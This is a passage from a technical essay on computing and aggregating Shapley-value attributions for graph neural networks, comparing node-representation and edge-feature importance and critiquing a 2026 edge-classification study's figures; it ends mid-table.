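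Gradient-based methods don't use coalitions. A gradient measures how fast the output changes as an input changes, and a neural network can compute the gradients for all 520 inputs in one backward pass. Integrated gradients, one such method, averages each input's gradient along a straight line from a baseline to the flow's actual values, then multiplies that average by the change in that input. With 100 lines per flow and 50 points on each line, 1,000 flows would need 5 million gradient computations, about a thousandth of the number of runs in the permutation example.

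Gradient-based methods such as integrated gradients do not generally give Shapley values. Suppose every input equals 1 and the baseline is all zeros. For f = a + 2bs, both methods give 1 to each input. For f = b²s, the Shapley values are 1/2 each, while integrated gradients gives 2/3 to b and 1/3 to s. If b comes from a node representation and s is an edge feature, the two sources tie under Shapley values but not under integrated gradients. A study that used a gradient-based method should therefore name it, even if the software labels its output "SHAP values".

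### Exact bounds for small numbers of inputs

In *Verified SHAP*, Boetius and colleagues instead present an algorithm, VeriSHAP, that computes a lower and an upper bound guaranteed to contain the true Shapley value. It starts with all coalitions in one group and uses neural network verification techniques to bound the model's output across the group. It then splits the group into coalitions with a particular player and coalitions without it. Smaller groups usually have narrower output ranges, and adding up the ranges with the Shapley weights gives bounds on each attribution. Once a group's range shrinks to a single value, the algorithm does not need to evaluate its coalitions individually.

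Boetius and colleagues compared VeriSHAP with ExactSHAP, an optimised program that lists every coalition. ExactSHAP ran out of graphics memory on datasets with more than 20 inputs. VeriSHAP computed exact values for up to 25 inputs, taking a median of 316 seconds at that size. On a sonar dataset with 60 inputs, it took 13 seconds to find bounds within 10 per cent of the model's output on either side. On three other datasets, with 28, 56 and 58 inputs, it did not find tight bounds.

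Exact computation can sometimes handle more players if many coalitions give the same output. For a model that recognises handwritten digits, computing exact values for 64 square regions of an image took 34 seconds, although 64 players have more than 10^19 coalitions.

Most of the networks for tabular data were small, with no more than three hidden layers of 64 neurons. The shape of the function each neuron computes was a bigger obstacle than network size. On a mushroom dataset with 22 inputs, Boetius and colleagues increased a single hidden layer from 1 neuron to 32,768, and the running time grew only in proportion to the number of parameters. A network with 8 piecewise-linear neurons took 25 seconds, while one with 8 smoothly curved tanh neurons took 670 seconds. A head with 520 separate players would be far beyond the largest tabular case, even if the network were modest.

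The exact values are also useful for testing estimators. In these tests, LeverageSHAP was more accurate than KernelSHAP, while TreeMSR, a recent method that performs well on tree models, was erratic on neural networks. A single KernelSHAP run was faster than VeriSHAP but gave no estimate of its error. Repeating KernelSHAP 100 times to measure that error took 346 seconds on the mushroom data, compared with 25 seconds for computing the exact values.

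### Choosing which predictions to explain

Once the computation per prediction is manageable, the analyst still has to choose which predictions to explain. A uniform sample keeps the data's mix of classes, so rare classes barely appear. The synthetic payments in Hieu's dissertation include 30,819 fraudulent transactions and 1,467,358 normal ones, so a uniform sample of 1,000 would contain about 21 frauds.

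A class-stratified sample takes a fixed number of cases from each class, such as 500 frauds and 500 normal payments. This gives a much better estimate for frauds, because the standard error of a mean is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the sample size. The standard error is about 22 per cent of the standard deviation with 21 cases and 4.5 per cent with 500.

However, an unweighted average of the 1,000 results would give frauds more weight than they have in the actual data. Suppose the edge features have a mean absolute attribution of 0.02 for normal payments and 0.10 for frauds. The unweighted average of the stratified sample is 0.06, but the average over the actual data is 0.022, because only 2.1 per cent of payments are frauds. An analyst who wants a single overall figure should weight each class by its real share, though reporting the classes separately is usually more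 informative.

The explained sample is separate from the background sample, which supplies the values for absent inputs. An analyst could explain only attacks against a background of benign flows to find out what separates attacks from ordinary traffic. Using attacks for both samples would show what separates one attack from another.

Explaining more flows makes the average more precise. But if every explanation uses the same 100 background rows, any peculiarity in those rows affects all the explanations in the same way, and adding flows will not remove it. Repeating the comparison with a second sample of 100 rows is a simple check for this.

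### How precise is the average?

For 1,000 independently chosen flows, the standard error of a mean absolute attribution is about 3.2 per cent of the standard deviation. If most flows have attributions near zero and a few have very large ones, the standard deviation can be several times the mean, which makes the error a correspondingly larger percentage of the mean.

This calculation can understate the error for graph data, because flows from one address share that address's node representation. Suppose the 1,000 flows come from 20 senders, with 50 flows each, and the attributions of two flows from the same sender have a correlation of 0.5. The usual formula for clustered samples multiplies the variance by 1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5, so the standard error rises fivefold, to 16 per cent of the standard deviation. Intrusion datasets in which a few addresses launch all the attacks are particularly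 prone to this problem.

A bootstrap can handle both the clustering and the comparison between categories. The analyst draws senders at random with replacement, keeps all of each sender's sampled flows, and recalculates the node and edge averages. After a few hundred repetitions, the spread of the ratio between the two averages shows how much the ratio depends on which senders were in the sample. Resampling the ratio directly is better than comparing two separate error bars, because both averages come from the same flows.

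Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *φ-Table*, object to the common practice of publishing a SHAP ranking without any measure of uncertainty. Their method selects the inputs with the highest mean absolute SHAP values and fits a linear regression that predicts the model's output from them. The table gives each selected input's importance alongside its regression coefficient, with a standard error and a confidence interval. It also reports how closely the regression matches the model and how much the coefficients change when the explained sample is resampled.

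The added columns are useful because importance has no direction. Kim and colleagues give the example of a model whose output depends on the square of an input that is equally likely to be positive or negative. Such an input can have a large mean absolute attribution and a regression coefficient of zero. But the standard errors and stability scores they report are for the regression coefficients, and a comparison of nodes and edges needs error bars on the mean absolute SHAP values in the same table.

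Error bars from one trained model also leave out the variation between training runs. Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng (2026), in *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality*, explained 40 trained models, an unusually large number. Each model used 30 features to score the individual claims in a language model's solutions to mathematics problems, so that a filter could remove doubtful claims. The 40 models came from five splits of the data at each of eight target error rates. Hittesdorf and colleagues ran KernelSHAP on up to 500 claims for each model, using 100 background claims.

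The most important feature measured a claim's connections within the graph of reasoning steps. Its mean absolute SHAP value was 0.602, with a standard deviation of 0.428. Hittesdorf and colleagues present the standard deviation as a measure of variation across models, but they calculated it from about 20,000 values pooled over all the models and claims, so it mixes differences between models with differences between claims. The standard error of the mean would be about 0.003 if all the variation were between independent claims, and about 0.07 if it were all between independent models. We can't determine which is closer from the published figures. We could have if the paper had reported the spread of the 40 per-model averages.

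KernelSHAP itself probably contributes very little of the spread. The models were logistic regressions, and Hittesdorf and colleagues explained the linear score before it was converted to a probability, so they could have computed the exact values with the one-line formula for linear models.

In the same study, the feature ranking changed between datasets. One feature measured how often a claim reappeared when the language model answered the question again. It ranked third on the mathematics problems, with a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.180. On a broader set of questions, which had shorter chains of reasoning, it ranked first with a value of at least 0.94.

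For nodes and edges, the equivalent precaution is to train the graph model several times, calculate both category averages for each run, and report how they vary. An analyst who compares only one model from before a training change with one from after it cannot tell whether the averages differ because of the change or because of ordinary variation between runs.

### Noise becomes importance when the signs are dropped

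Averaging over many flows tends to cancel random errors in signed attributions but not in absolute ones, because estimates of −0.01 and 0.01 both count as 0.01 when the sign is dropped.

Suppose an input's true attribution is 0 for every flow, and its estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.01. The average absolute error is then

0.01 × √(2/π) ≈ 0.008

and this is the importance the input will appear to have. If all 512 node numbers were like this, their total would be about 4.1. The total for 8 edge features would be about 0.06. The node representations would seem to matter 64 times as much as the edge features, although neither contributed anything.

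Averaging per input instead of summing removes the factor of 64, since both categories then score 0.008. But both averages still have the same noise floor, so the two sources look more alike than they are. If the true averages were 0.002 and 0.02, the ratio of 10 would shrink noticeably, because noise inflates the smaller attributions most. An attribution equal to one standard deviation of the noise is overestimated by about 17 per cent on average, while one equal to three standard deviations is almost unaffected.

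The noise in an input's estimate depends on the estimator. In permutation sampling, an input that the head ignores gets exactly zero in every pass. The bias comes from inputs that raise the output in some passes and lower it in others, such as an input whose value is close to the background average. With KernelSHAP, even an ignored input can get a nonzero estimate, because the regression may attribute to it some of the error left over from other inputs.

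Explaining more flows only measures the 0.008 more precisely, so the analyst has to reduce the noise in each explanation. Using four times as many orders halves that noise and also shows whether a node total is mostly noise. If a total of 4.1 falls to about 2, most of it was noise, whereas a total that barely changes reflects real attributions.

A second test uses two independent sets of estimates for the same flows, each with its own orders and background rows. The analyst multiplies each estimate in one set by the sign of the matching estimate in the other. On average, the product is zero when the true attribution is zero, and otherwise no larger than the true absolute value. The absolute values of the original estimates are, on average, no smaller than the true absolute value. Calculating both for the node representations and the edge features gives a lower and an upper estimate for each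 category. If the ranges for the two categories overlap, the analyst should use more orders before deciding which category is larger.

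## How should hundreds of attributions be combined into two categories?

Once the attributions for a flow are accurate enough to use, the analyst needs to combine all 520 into two numbers, one for each category. There are at least four rules for doing this, and their results can differ completely. In the formulas below, C is a category (all the node numbers, or all the edge features), n_C is the number of inputs in it, and φ_i is the attribution of input i for one flow.

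- Summed Shapley value: add the attributions with their signs, then take the size of the result, | Σ φ_i |.
- Total size: drop every sign, then add, Σ |φ_i|.
- Average size: divide that total by the number of inputs, Σ |φ_i| / n_C.
- Group Shapley value: make the whole category one player, compute its attribution φ_C, and take the size, |φ_C|.

The analyst applies the chosen rule to each flow and then averages the results over all flows.

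For example, a model might take two node numbers, a and b, and one edge feature, s, and output f = 3a − 3b + s. If the flow has a = b = s = 1 and the baseline is all zeros, the attributions to a, b and s are 3, −3 and 1.

| Rule | Nodes | Edge |
|---|---|---|
| Summed Shapley value | 0 | 1 |
| Total size | 6 | 1 |
| Average size | 3 | 1 |
| Group Shapley value | 0 | 1 |

Replacing both node numbers with zeros leaves this flow's output at 1, so together they made no difference. Replacing either one alone changes the output by 3. The summed value measures the category's net effect, while the total size measures how large its parts' individual contributions are. The summed value is zero in the table because the two nodes' contributions cancel in this flow. A flow with a = 2 and b = 1 would have a node value of 3, and the average over flows would include it.

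In *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) call the signed sum a natural choice when every input belongs to exactly one category, because the category scores still add up to the change in the output. They used it to combine the attributions of individual genes into scores for sets of related genes, in models that predict Alzheimer's disease and breast cancer stage. Some genes belong to several sets, so they rescaled the sums to restore the correct total. Total sizes and average sizes aren't guaranteed to add up to the change in the output. In the table, the output rose by 1, but the total sizes add up to 7.

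### Large and small categories

With 512 node numbers and 8 edge features, using average attribution sizes instead of totals divides the ratio of nodes to edges by 64. If the node total is between 1 and 64 times the edge total, nodes rank higher by total and edge features rank higher by average. Suppose a typical node number has an attribution of size 0.002 and a typical edge feature has one of 0.05. The node total is then 1.02, which is 2.6 times the edge total of 0.4, but the edge average is 25 times the node average. Feng and colleagues report averages across all the dimensions of each category.

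Averages favour small categories because inputs that do nothing lower the average. If a team doubled the width of the node representations and the head ignored the new entries, the average size for nodes would halve, although the predictions would be identical. Total sizes favour large categories because every extra input with a small effect adds to the total, whether that effect is positive or negative. Sums of the signed values favour large categories less strongly, because attributions with random signs mostly cancel and their sum grows with the square root of how many there are. In the earlier example where every attribution was noise, the total sizes were 64 to 1, but the signed sums would be only about 8 to 1 if the errors were independent.

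The width of a node representation is an engineering decision. An analyst who reports either the total or the mean attribution for a category should also report its number of inputs, so that readers can convert one into the other.

### Category shares in link prediction

Researchers in other fields have compared categories of inputs in the same way, usually by turning total sizes into percentages. He, Ran and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering multi-order popularity and similarity mechanisms in link prediction by graphlet predictors*, did this for 550 real networks. Their model predicts whether two nodes are linked. It has 27 inputs, each based on how often the nodes occupy a certain position in graphlets, which are small patterns of two to four connected nodes. Fifteen of the inputs measure how popular the two nodes are, and twelve measure how similar they are, for example by counting their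 common neighbours. He and colleagues sorted the inputs into five categories, according to what they measure and how far from the two nodes the pattern reaches. They then computed

share of C = (sum of mean |φ_i| over C) / (sum of mean |φ_i| over all 27 inputs)

First-order similarity (similarity in the immediate neighbourhood) had a share of 54.8 per cent in a network of Norwegian company directors, where a link means that two people sit on the same board. It had the largest share in 122 of 124 economic networks, 117 of 124 social networks and 58 per cent of biological networks, the lowest rate for any type of network.

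Totals favour large categories, which makes part of this result more convincing. Twelve of the 27 inputs are popularity counts that reach beyond the immediate neighbourhood, yet neither of the two categories they form came first in more than a handful of networks.

Assigning inputs to categories is a weaker step, because some inputs fit both. He and colleagues classify the input M3 as a measure of similarity, but they also note that it contains some information about popularity and is closely related to a standard popularity index. M3 was the most important single input in 63 per cent of the economic networks, so moving it to the popularity category could change which category ranks higher in many of them. Node representations are also hard to classify when message passing has mixed edge features into them.

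### Text against images

The closest parallel to the comparison of nodes with edges comes from models that take both text and images. Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, wanted to know whether such models really use both. Their players are tokens (words or parts of words) and square patches of the image. For each prediction they compute the total size for each category and report the text share:

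text share = text total / (text total + image total)

They drop the signs first because they want to know whether a token is active, whichever way it pushes the output. They also cut the image into more, smaller patches when the text is longer, so that the two categories have similar numbers of players. Most images in their data end up as 16 patches.

Parcalabescu and Frank tested six models on pictures paired with correct captions and with captions containing a deliberate error. For the correct captions, the average text share was 50.7 per cent for CLIP, which processes text and image separately until the last step. It was 41.9 per cent for LXMERT, which mixes them earlier, and between 56.0 and 62.4 per cent for four versions of a third model, ALBEF. Earlier studies disagreed about whether such models rely more on text or images, and these results suggest that the answer depends on the model.

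The share also measures something different from accuracy. Between two counting tests, LXMERT's accuracy fell from 69.2 to 42.6 per cent, while its text share fell only from 47.3 to 46.4 per cent.

Some of this stability may come from estimation error. Parcalabescu and Frank sampled about 80 coalitions for a typical caption. They expected the errors to average out over a dataset, but errors in absolute attributions don't. Because the two categories are about the same size, the errors would pull every share towards 50 per cent, so the true differences between the models could be larger than the published ones.

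The two studies also average in different orders. He et al. average the sizes of the attributions over all predictions and then compute each category's share, whereas Parcalabescu and Frank compute the shares for each prediction and then average them. Suppose the node and edge totals are 0.9 and 0.1 for one flow, and 0.001 and 0.009 for another. The nodes' shares are 90 and 10 per cent, which average to 50 per cent. Adding the sizes first gives the nodes 0.901 out of 1.010, or 89 per cent. Averaging the shares gives flows whose output barely differed from the baseline as much weight as any other.

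Shares usefully stay the same when every logit is multiplied by ten. But a share can rise just because the other category's contribution fell, so comparing two models also requires the sizes of the contributions.

*MM-SHAP* covered models that return a single score. *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (2024) extends the measure to models that write an answer one token at a time, so each input has a separate attribution for each output token. For each output token, the method divides each input's attribution by the sum of the absolute values of all the attributions, keeping its sign. It averages these ratios over the answer, then takes the absolute values of the averages and sums them within each category. If an image patch has a ratio of 0.2 for one output token and −0.2 for the next, its average over the two is zero, so it adds nothing to the image's share even though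 it affected both tokens. Taking absolute values before averaging would give the patch an average of 0.2.

### The axes of an embedding are arbitrary

Adding up the absolute values of token attributions makes sense because each token is a recognisable unit. The individual entries of a node representation are not recognisable units, and the sum of their absolute attributions depends on which axes the model happens to use.

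Suppose the part of the head that deals with nodes computes z₁ − z₂, so its weights are (1, −1). The representation is z = (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0). The attributions are 1 and −1, and their sizes total 2. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees, so that the model stores these two numbers instead:

u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

w = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

To produce the same output as before, the head computes −√2 × w. For this flow, u = √2 and w = 0. The head does not use u, and w equals its baseline, so both attributions are zero. The rotated model makes the same prediction as the original for every input, but its node total is 0 instead of 2.

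The same calculation works for any linear head. Let c be the list of weights and d the difference between the representation and the baseline. Rotating the axes doesn't change the signed sum, Σ c_i d_i, but the total size, Σ |c_i d_i|, can be anything from the absolute value of the signed sum up to the length of c times the length of d. In the example these limits are 0 and √2 × √2 = 2, so the original axes gave the largest possible total. The range is wide for vectors with many entries. If c and d point in unrelated directions in 256 dimensions, the lower limit is typically about a twentieth of the upper one.

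Training does not necessarily fix the axes of the representation. The first layer of a typical head multiplies the representation by a weight matrix, and a different matrix can exactly undo any rotation. If the last step of message passing is also a multiplication by a weight matrix, changing both matrices can rotate the representations without affecting any prediction, so two training runs may well end up with different axes. A last step that sets negative numbers to zero constrains the axes more, but it doesn't give the individual entries a meaning.

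Edge features have less of this problem because the designers of the flow record chose the axes, with quantities such as duration and bytes recorded separately. The arbitrary part of a comparison by total size therefore comes almost entirely from the node side, and it can raise or lower the ratio of nodes to edges. Dividing by the number of inputs doesn't help, because it only scales each total by a constant.

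Summing the signed attributions removes the problem for linear heads but not for others, as the credit-scoring example from *Why Groups Matter* showed. The group Shapley value avoids the problem for any head, because a rotation only re-encodes inputs that belong to the same player.

### One player per category

Jullum and colleagues call this approach groupShapley. They keep Shapley's formula and replace the single inputs with groups. For G groups, the attribution of group C is

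φ_C = Σ [ |T|! (G − |T| − 1)! / G! ] × [ v(T ∪ C) − v(T) ]

where T runs over every set of groups that lacks C, and |T| is the number of groups in it. The result has all the usual properties of Shapley values, with groups in the place of inputs. With 50 inputs in 5 groups, the number of terms in the sum falls by a factor of more than 10^13.

With the node representations as one player and the edge features as the other, there are only four coalitions, and the formula reduces to

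φ_node = ½ [ v(node) − v(∅) ] + ½ [ v(both) − v(edge) ]

φ_edge = ½ [ v(edge) − v(∅) ] + ½ [ v(both) − v(node) ]

Each line averages what the category adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes second. To get the four values with background data, the analyst does the following:

1. For v(both), run the head on the flow as it is.
2. For v(node), keep the flow's z_i and z_j, borrow S_ij from each background flow in turn, and average the outputs.
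3. For v(edge), keep S_ij, borrow z_i and z_j together from each background flow, and average.
4. For v(∅), average the outputs for the background flows themselves.

For 1,000 flows and 100 background flows, this takes 201,100 runs of the head, compared with 5.2 billion for the permutation sampling described earlier. The results are exact for that background, so no noise from sampling coalitions inflates the absolute values, although a different background sample would give somewhat different results.

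The group value is not a summary of the single attributions, and an analyst who has only those cannot recover it. Consider f = a − 5b − s + 6abs at a = b = s = 1, with a baseline of zeros. The attributions are 3, −3 and 1, exactly as in the model at the start. But now v(node) = −4, v(edge) = −1 and v(both) = 1, which gives

φ_node = ½ (−4) + ½ (1 + 1) = −1

φ_edge = ½ (−1) + ½ (1 + 4) = 2

Here the group values are −1 and 2, whereas the summed values are 0 and 1.

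The four coalitions also contain a third figure worth publishing:

v(both) − v(node) − v(edge) + v(∅)

This is the part of the output that the two categories produce only together, and the formula splits it equally between them. In the last example it is 6. A reader who sees only −1 and 2 can't tell how heavily the two categories depend on each other.

### Why adding and grouping disagree

Adding up the Shapley values in each category can give a different split from treating each category as a single player. The simplest example is f = a × b × s, where a and b are node inputs and s is an edge input, evaluated at (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zeros. The output is 1 when all three inputs are present and 0 otherwise, so each input has a Shapley value of 1/3. Adding these values gives the nodes 2/3 and the edge 1/3. With one player per category, the output is 0 unless both players are present,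 so each gets 1/2.

Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2023), in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, explain the mismatch by breaking the output into interactions, which are effects that each belong to a particular set of inputs. Their example is "raining cats and dogs", which means heavy rain only when all four words are present. They prove that the Shapley value divides each interaction equally among its members, so each of the four words gets a quarter of that effect.

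The size of the disagreement follows directly. Take an interaction of strength I that involves p node numbers and q edge features, with at least one of each. Adding single attributions gives the nodes p/(p + q) of it. The group version gives them half, because an effect that needs both categories is an effect shared by two players. The difference is

I × (p − q) / (2(p + q))

| Inputs in the interaction | Nodes' part, by adding | Nodes' part, as one player |
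|---|---|---|
| 1 node number, 1 edge feature | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 node numbers, 1 edge feature | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 2 node numbers, 2 edge features | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 node number, 3 edge features | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 512 node numbers, 8 edge features | 0.985 | 1/2 |

If an interaction involves only one category, both rules give that category all of it. If an interaction is between two inputs from different categories, both rules give each category half. The two rules therefore agree on every pairwise interaction. A head that does nothing more complicated than multiply node numbers by edge features in pairs will give the same result under both rules, for any fixed baseline and for any average over baselines. The earlier example, f = a + 2bs, has only a pairwise interaction, and both rules give the nodes 2 and the edge 1.

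The choice of output can by itself make the summed and group values disagree. If f = a + 2bs is a logit and the analyst explains the probability instead, the logistic function makes all three inputs interact. The summed values are then 0.315 for the nodes and 0.137 for the edge, a ratio of 2.3, while the group values are 0.342 and 0.111, a ratio of 3.1.

Zheng and colleagues also propose a score for a set of inputs that, unlike the group Shapley value, counts only interactions containing every member of the set. In f = a + 2bs, no interaction contains both a and b, so the pair would score zero, although the nodes account for 2 of the 3 units of output. The score is useful for checking whether a few inputs act as a unit. In a language model that classifies film reviews, "mesmerizing performances" scored 0.74 out of 1 on a related measure, but "rivaling blair", which cuts the film title *Blair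 Witch* in half, scored only 0.43. For a category of 512 numbers, almost no interaction would contain them all.

### Correlated categories

Jullum and colleagues prove that adding and grouping give the same values under two conditions. The model's output must be a sum of separate functions, one for each group, and the groups must be statistically independent. Each group's value is then its own function's output minus that function's average. Jullum and colleagues note that real data rarely meet both conditions.

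Independence matters here because the value function is conditional, so it can give credit to inputs that the head ignores. Suppose the head uses only the edge feature s. The model is then additive, but in the data the node numbers a and b are always exact copies of s. Each of the three inputs gets a third of the credit, so the nodes get 2/3 in total, while the group version gives each category half. With 512 copies among the node numbers, adding would give the nodes 99.8 per cent of the credit for an output that the head computes entirely from the edge. With a fixed baseline, both rules would give all the credit to the edge.

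In three simulations, Jullum and colleagues measured the average gap between the two rules. They used ten normally distributed inputs, in either three groups (of four, four and two) or five groups of two, and explained 100 cases per setting. They scaled every model's output to a standard deviation of 1 to make the gaps comparable.

The first simulation used linear regressions with the correlation between inputs set at 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 or 0.9. The gap widened as the correlation increased, and it was larger with three groups than with five. Products of inputs from different groups did not widen it, as expected from the table of interactions.

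In the third simulation, the correlation within each group stayed at 0.87 while the correlation between groups varied. The gap was small when the groups were only weakly correlated, however closely the inputs within a group were correlated. With five groups, only a strong correlation between groups made a noticeable difference. For nodes and edges, this means correlation among the 512 node numbers matters much less than correlation between those numbers and the edge features.

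The second simulation replaced the straight lines with cosine curves and added terms of the form ab + ab² + a²b. When these terms linked inputs from different groups, Jullum and colleagues found a large gap between the two rules even at zero correlation, which they attribute to the non-linear interactions. But each of these terms involves only two inputs, so the interaction argument implies that the two rules should agree exactly when the inputs are independent, and something else must have produced the gap. Jullum and colleagues estimated each expected value from 1,000 random draws. Error in those estimates is one possible source, although it isn't obvious why it would affect this model so much more than the others.

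### A summed score can move the wrong way

Jullum and colleagues see no reason to prefer summed values, which take longer to compute and are not proper Shapley values for the groups. Chen and colleagues object in *Why Groups Matter* that a category's summed value can fall when one of its inputs changes in a way that should raise it.

Their example is a model that outputs a probability, with three inputs and a baseline of zeros:

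f = σ(−10 + 10x₁ + 10x₂ − 10x₃)

where σ is the logistic function. Let x₁ and x₂ form one category, such as the number of late payments and the amount owed. At (2, 2, 2), the two inputs have attributions of 2/3 each, so their summed value is 1.33. Raising x₁ to 4 can only push the output up, but the summed value drops to about 1.17. Doubling x₁ means that it now outweighs x₃ without any help from x₂, so x₂ loses more credit than x₁ gains. The group Shapley value is about 1 in both cases.

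The figure of 1.33 also shows that summed probability attributions can exceed 1, although individual attributions and group Shapley values cannot.

The same thing happened with a credit-scoring model trained on a public dataset. Chen and colleagues took a borrower with two payments more than 90 days late, two that were 60 to 89 days late and five that were 30 to 59 days late. They then moved one payment from the 30-to-59-day class to the 60-to-89-day class. This made the borrower's record worse, but the sum of the attributions for the three payment counts went down. When they treated the three counts as a single group, the group's attribution did not go down.

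In the analogous case for a flow, the node representation would change in a direction the head treats as more suspicious while the summed node score shrank. A bank can spot this by looking at late payments, but nobody could spot it by looking at the entries of a node representation, so the guarantee is arguably more useful for nodes than for credit records.

### Owen values

A group value doesn't show how much each input in the group contributed. An analyst may be content to leave the entries of an embedding unexplained but still want to know whether duration or byte count mattered more. Owen values, which the game theorist Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977, first divide the output between the groups, then divide each group's value among its members.

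In terms of orders of arrival, an Owen value is the ordinary Shapley average restricted to orders in which each group arrives as an unbroken block. With a and b in one group and s in the other, four of the six orders qualify: a, b, s; b, a, s; s, a, b; and s, b, a. The formula that Chen and colleagues give for the first member of the pair has four terms, each with a weight of one quarter:

Owen value of a = ¼ [v(a) − v(∅)] + ¼ [v(a, b) − v(b)] + ¼ [v(a, s) − v(s)] + ¼ [v(a, b, s) − v(b, s)]

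For the product f = a × b × s, only the last input added changes the output. Across the four orders, s is last twice, and a and b are last once each. The Owen values are therefore 1/4 for a, 1/4 for b and 1/2 for s, whereas the Shapley values are 1/3 each. For every model, the Owen values within a group add up to the group Shapley value, which here is 1/2 for a and b together.

For the computer network, it is practical to treat all the nodes as a single player and compute Owen values for the eight edge features. The edge features have 256 subsets, each with the nodes present or absent, which makes 512 coalitions. With 1,000 flows and 100 background flows, that takes about 51 million runs of the head, or under a minute at a million runs per second. The eight values add up to the edge category's group value, so they add detail without changing the comparison. They have to be added with their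 signs, because adding their absolute values would bring back the cancellation problem.

The sender and the receiver play different parts in an attack, so an analyst might use three players, z_i, z_j and S_ij. If the head relies on an interaction among all three, counting the nodes separately raises their combined share of it from 1/2 to 2/3. Owen values can again keep the node total the same while giving separate figures for sender and receiver, with the two addresses as members of the node group. Jullum and colleagues say that there is no gold standard for choosing groups and suggest that several groupings of the same prediction may be informative.

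## What did the 2026 edge classification study find, and do its numbers support its reading?

In May 2026, Feng and colleagues used Shapley values to examine a new training method, the Causal Edge Classification Framework (CECF). They concluded that CECF corrected an over-reliance on edge features in a model of computer network traffic. Their figures suggest that this model shifted some weight from its edge features to its node representations, but they don't show that the original model relied on edge features too much or that the shift improved it.

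### What CECF changes

Two nodes usually exist before the edge between them, so they may influence both the edge's features and its class. In causal inference, a confounder is something that affects both a treatment and its outcome. For example, if doctors give larger doses to sicker patients, severity affects both the dose and the recovery. Kazemi and Ester (2023), in *Adversarially Balanced Representation for Continuous Treatment Effect Estimation*, studied treatments described by a single continuous number, such as a dose. Their method learns a description of the patients that is less closely tied to the treatment they received.

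CECF applies this idea to graphs, with the edge features as the treatment, the edge's class as the outcome and the nodes as the confounder. For each batch of training edges, it does two things:

1. A helper network learns to predict the edge features S_ij from the node representations z_i and z_j. Its average squared error is L_rep.
2. The graph network and the prediction head learn to classify the edges, while the graph network also tries to make the helper's error larger. Together they minimise L_pre − γ L_rep, where L_pre is the usual classification loss and γ sets the strength of the second aim.

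Feng and colleagues tried five values of γ on three datasets, and 0.001 gave the best accuracy on each.

CECF also has a different prediction head. The ordinary models pass the node representations and edge features through a small neural network, whereas CECF uses cross-attention. It turns the edge features into a "query" and the node representations into "keys" and "values", then mixes the values, giving more weight to those whose keys better match the query.

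### The datasets and the accuracy results

The six datasets come from Cheng and colleagues. The node numbers below count both nodes of an edge.

| Dataset | Edge | Class to predict | Node numbers | Edge features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin-alpha | One user's rating of another | Trust or distrust, in 2 or 4 classes | 128 | 384 |
| HSPPI | Interaction between two proteins | Direct or indirect | 256 | 768 |
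| Epinions | One reviewer's view of another | Trust or distrust | 512 | 768 |
| Reddit | Post linking two communities | Negative or not | 256 | 86 |
| NID | Network flow | 9 classes of traffic | 512 | 8 |
| MAG | Paper by two co-authors | Field of study, in 10 classes | 256 | 256 |

Feng and colleagues trained three standard graph networks (GCN, GAT and ChebNet) with and without CECF. They used seven tasks, two of them on the Bitcoin-alpha dataset, which gave 21 comparisons across the three networks. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class. A model that always predicts the same class scores 0.5 with two classes and 0.11 with nine.

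CECF raised balanced accuracy in 12 of the 21 comparisons, lowered it in seven and left it unchanged in two. It did better when combined with TopoEdge, Cheng and colleagues' method for datasets with very unequal classes. On NID with GCN, TopoEdge alone scored 0.627 and the combination 0.733.

### How Feng and colleagues calculated the scores

The 2026 study computed Shapley values for each model on 1,000 test edges drawn uniformly at random, then took the average absolute value for each category. The main text describes this as an average "across all dimensions", which suggests an average per input number.

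The description leaves out several things that a reader needs in order to interpret the scores:

- the method used to estimate the Shapley values
- the background data that stood in for absent inputs
- the output explained (a probability, a logit or a loss) and, with more than two classes, which class
- any error bars, or whether the scores come from one training run or several.

The study cites only Sundararajan and Najmi for Shapley values. Their paper is about the many versions that exist, so the citation doesn't identify which one the study used.

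The sample also weights the classes differently than balanced accuracy does. Injection attacks make up 62 per cent of the flows in NID, a larger share than in the full NF-ToN-IoT collection it comes from. About 620 of the 1,000 explained flows would therefore be injections, but injections count for only a ninth of balanced accuracy.

Feng and colleagues also used canonical correlation analysis (CCA) to measure how closely the node representations and edge features are related. CCA finds the weighted sum of the numbers in the node representations and the weighted sum of the edge features that correlate most strongly with each other. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.

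Each cell in the table below gives the figure for the ordinary model, then the figure for the model with CECF. Scores of 0.0000 are very small numbers rounded to zero.

| Task | Network | Node score | Edge score | CCA | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin-alpha, 2 classes | GCN | 0.0103 → 0.0480 | 0.0197 → 0.0254 | 0.570 → 0.604 | 0.798 → 0.866 |
| | GAT | 0.0102 → 0.0306 | 0.0257 → 0.0089 | 0.369 → 0.464 | 0.826 → 0.857 |
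| | ChebNet | 0.0206 → 0.0733 | 0.0222 → 0.0187 | 0.510 → 0.483 | 0.819 → 0.850 |
| HSPPI | GCN | 0.0000 → 0.7711 | 0.0000 → 0.0002 | 0.272 → 0.421 | 0.500 → 0.577 |
| | GAT | 0.0012 → 2,200.6812 | 0.0000 → 0.0000 | 0.218 → 0.290 | 0.500 → 0.511 |
| | ChebNet | 0.0000 → 35,230.5270 | 0.0000 → 0.0000 | 0.351 → 0.310 | 0.500 → 0.640 |
| Epinions | GCN | 0.0013 → 0.0030 | 0.0060 → 0.0042 | 0.803 → 0.814 | 0.756 → 0.733 |
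| | GAT | 0.0003 → 0.0041 | 0.0325 → 0.0049 | 0.480 → 0.759 | 0.726 → 0.657 |
| | ChebNet | 0.0021 → 0.0009 | 0.0000 → 0.0000 | 0.860 → 0.838 | 0.762 → 0.758 |
| Reddit | GCN | 0.0000 → 0.0187 | 0.0410 → 0.0109 | 0.368 → 0.371 | 0.744 → 0.772 |
| | GAT | 0.0002 → 0.0108 | 0.0000 → 0.0202 | 0.410 → 0.446 | 0.539 → 0.777 |
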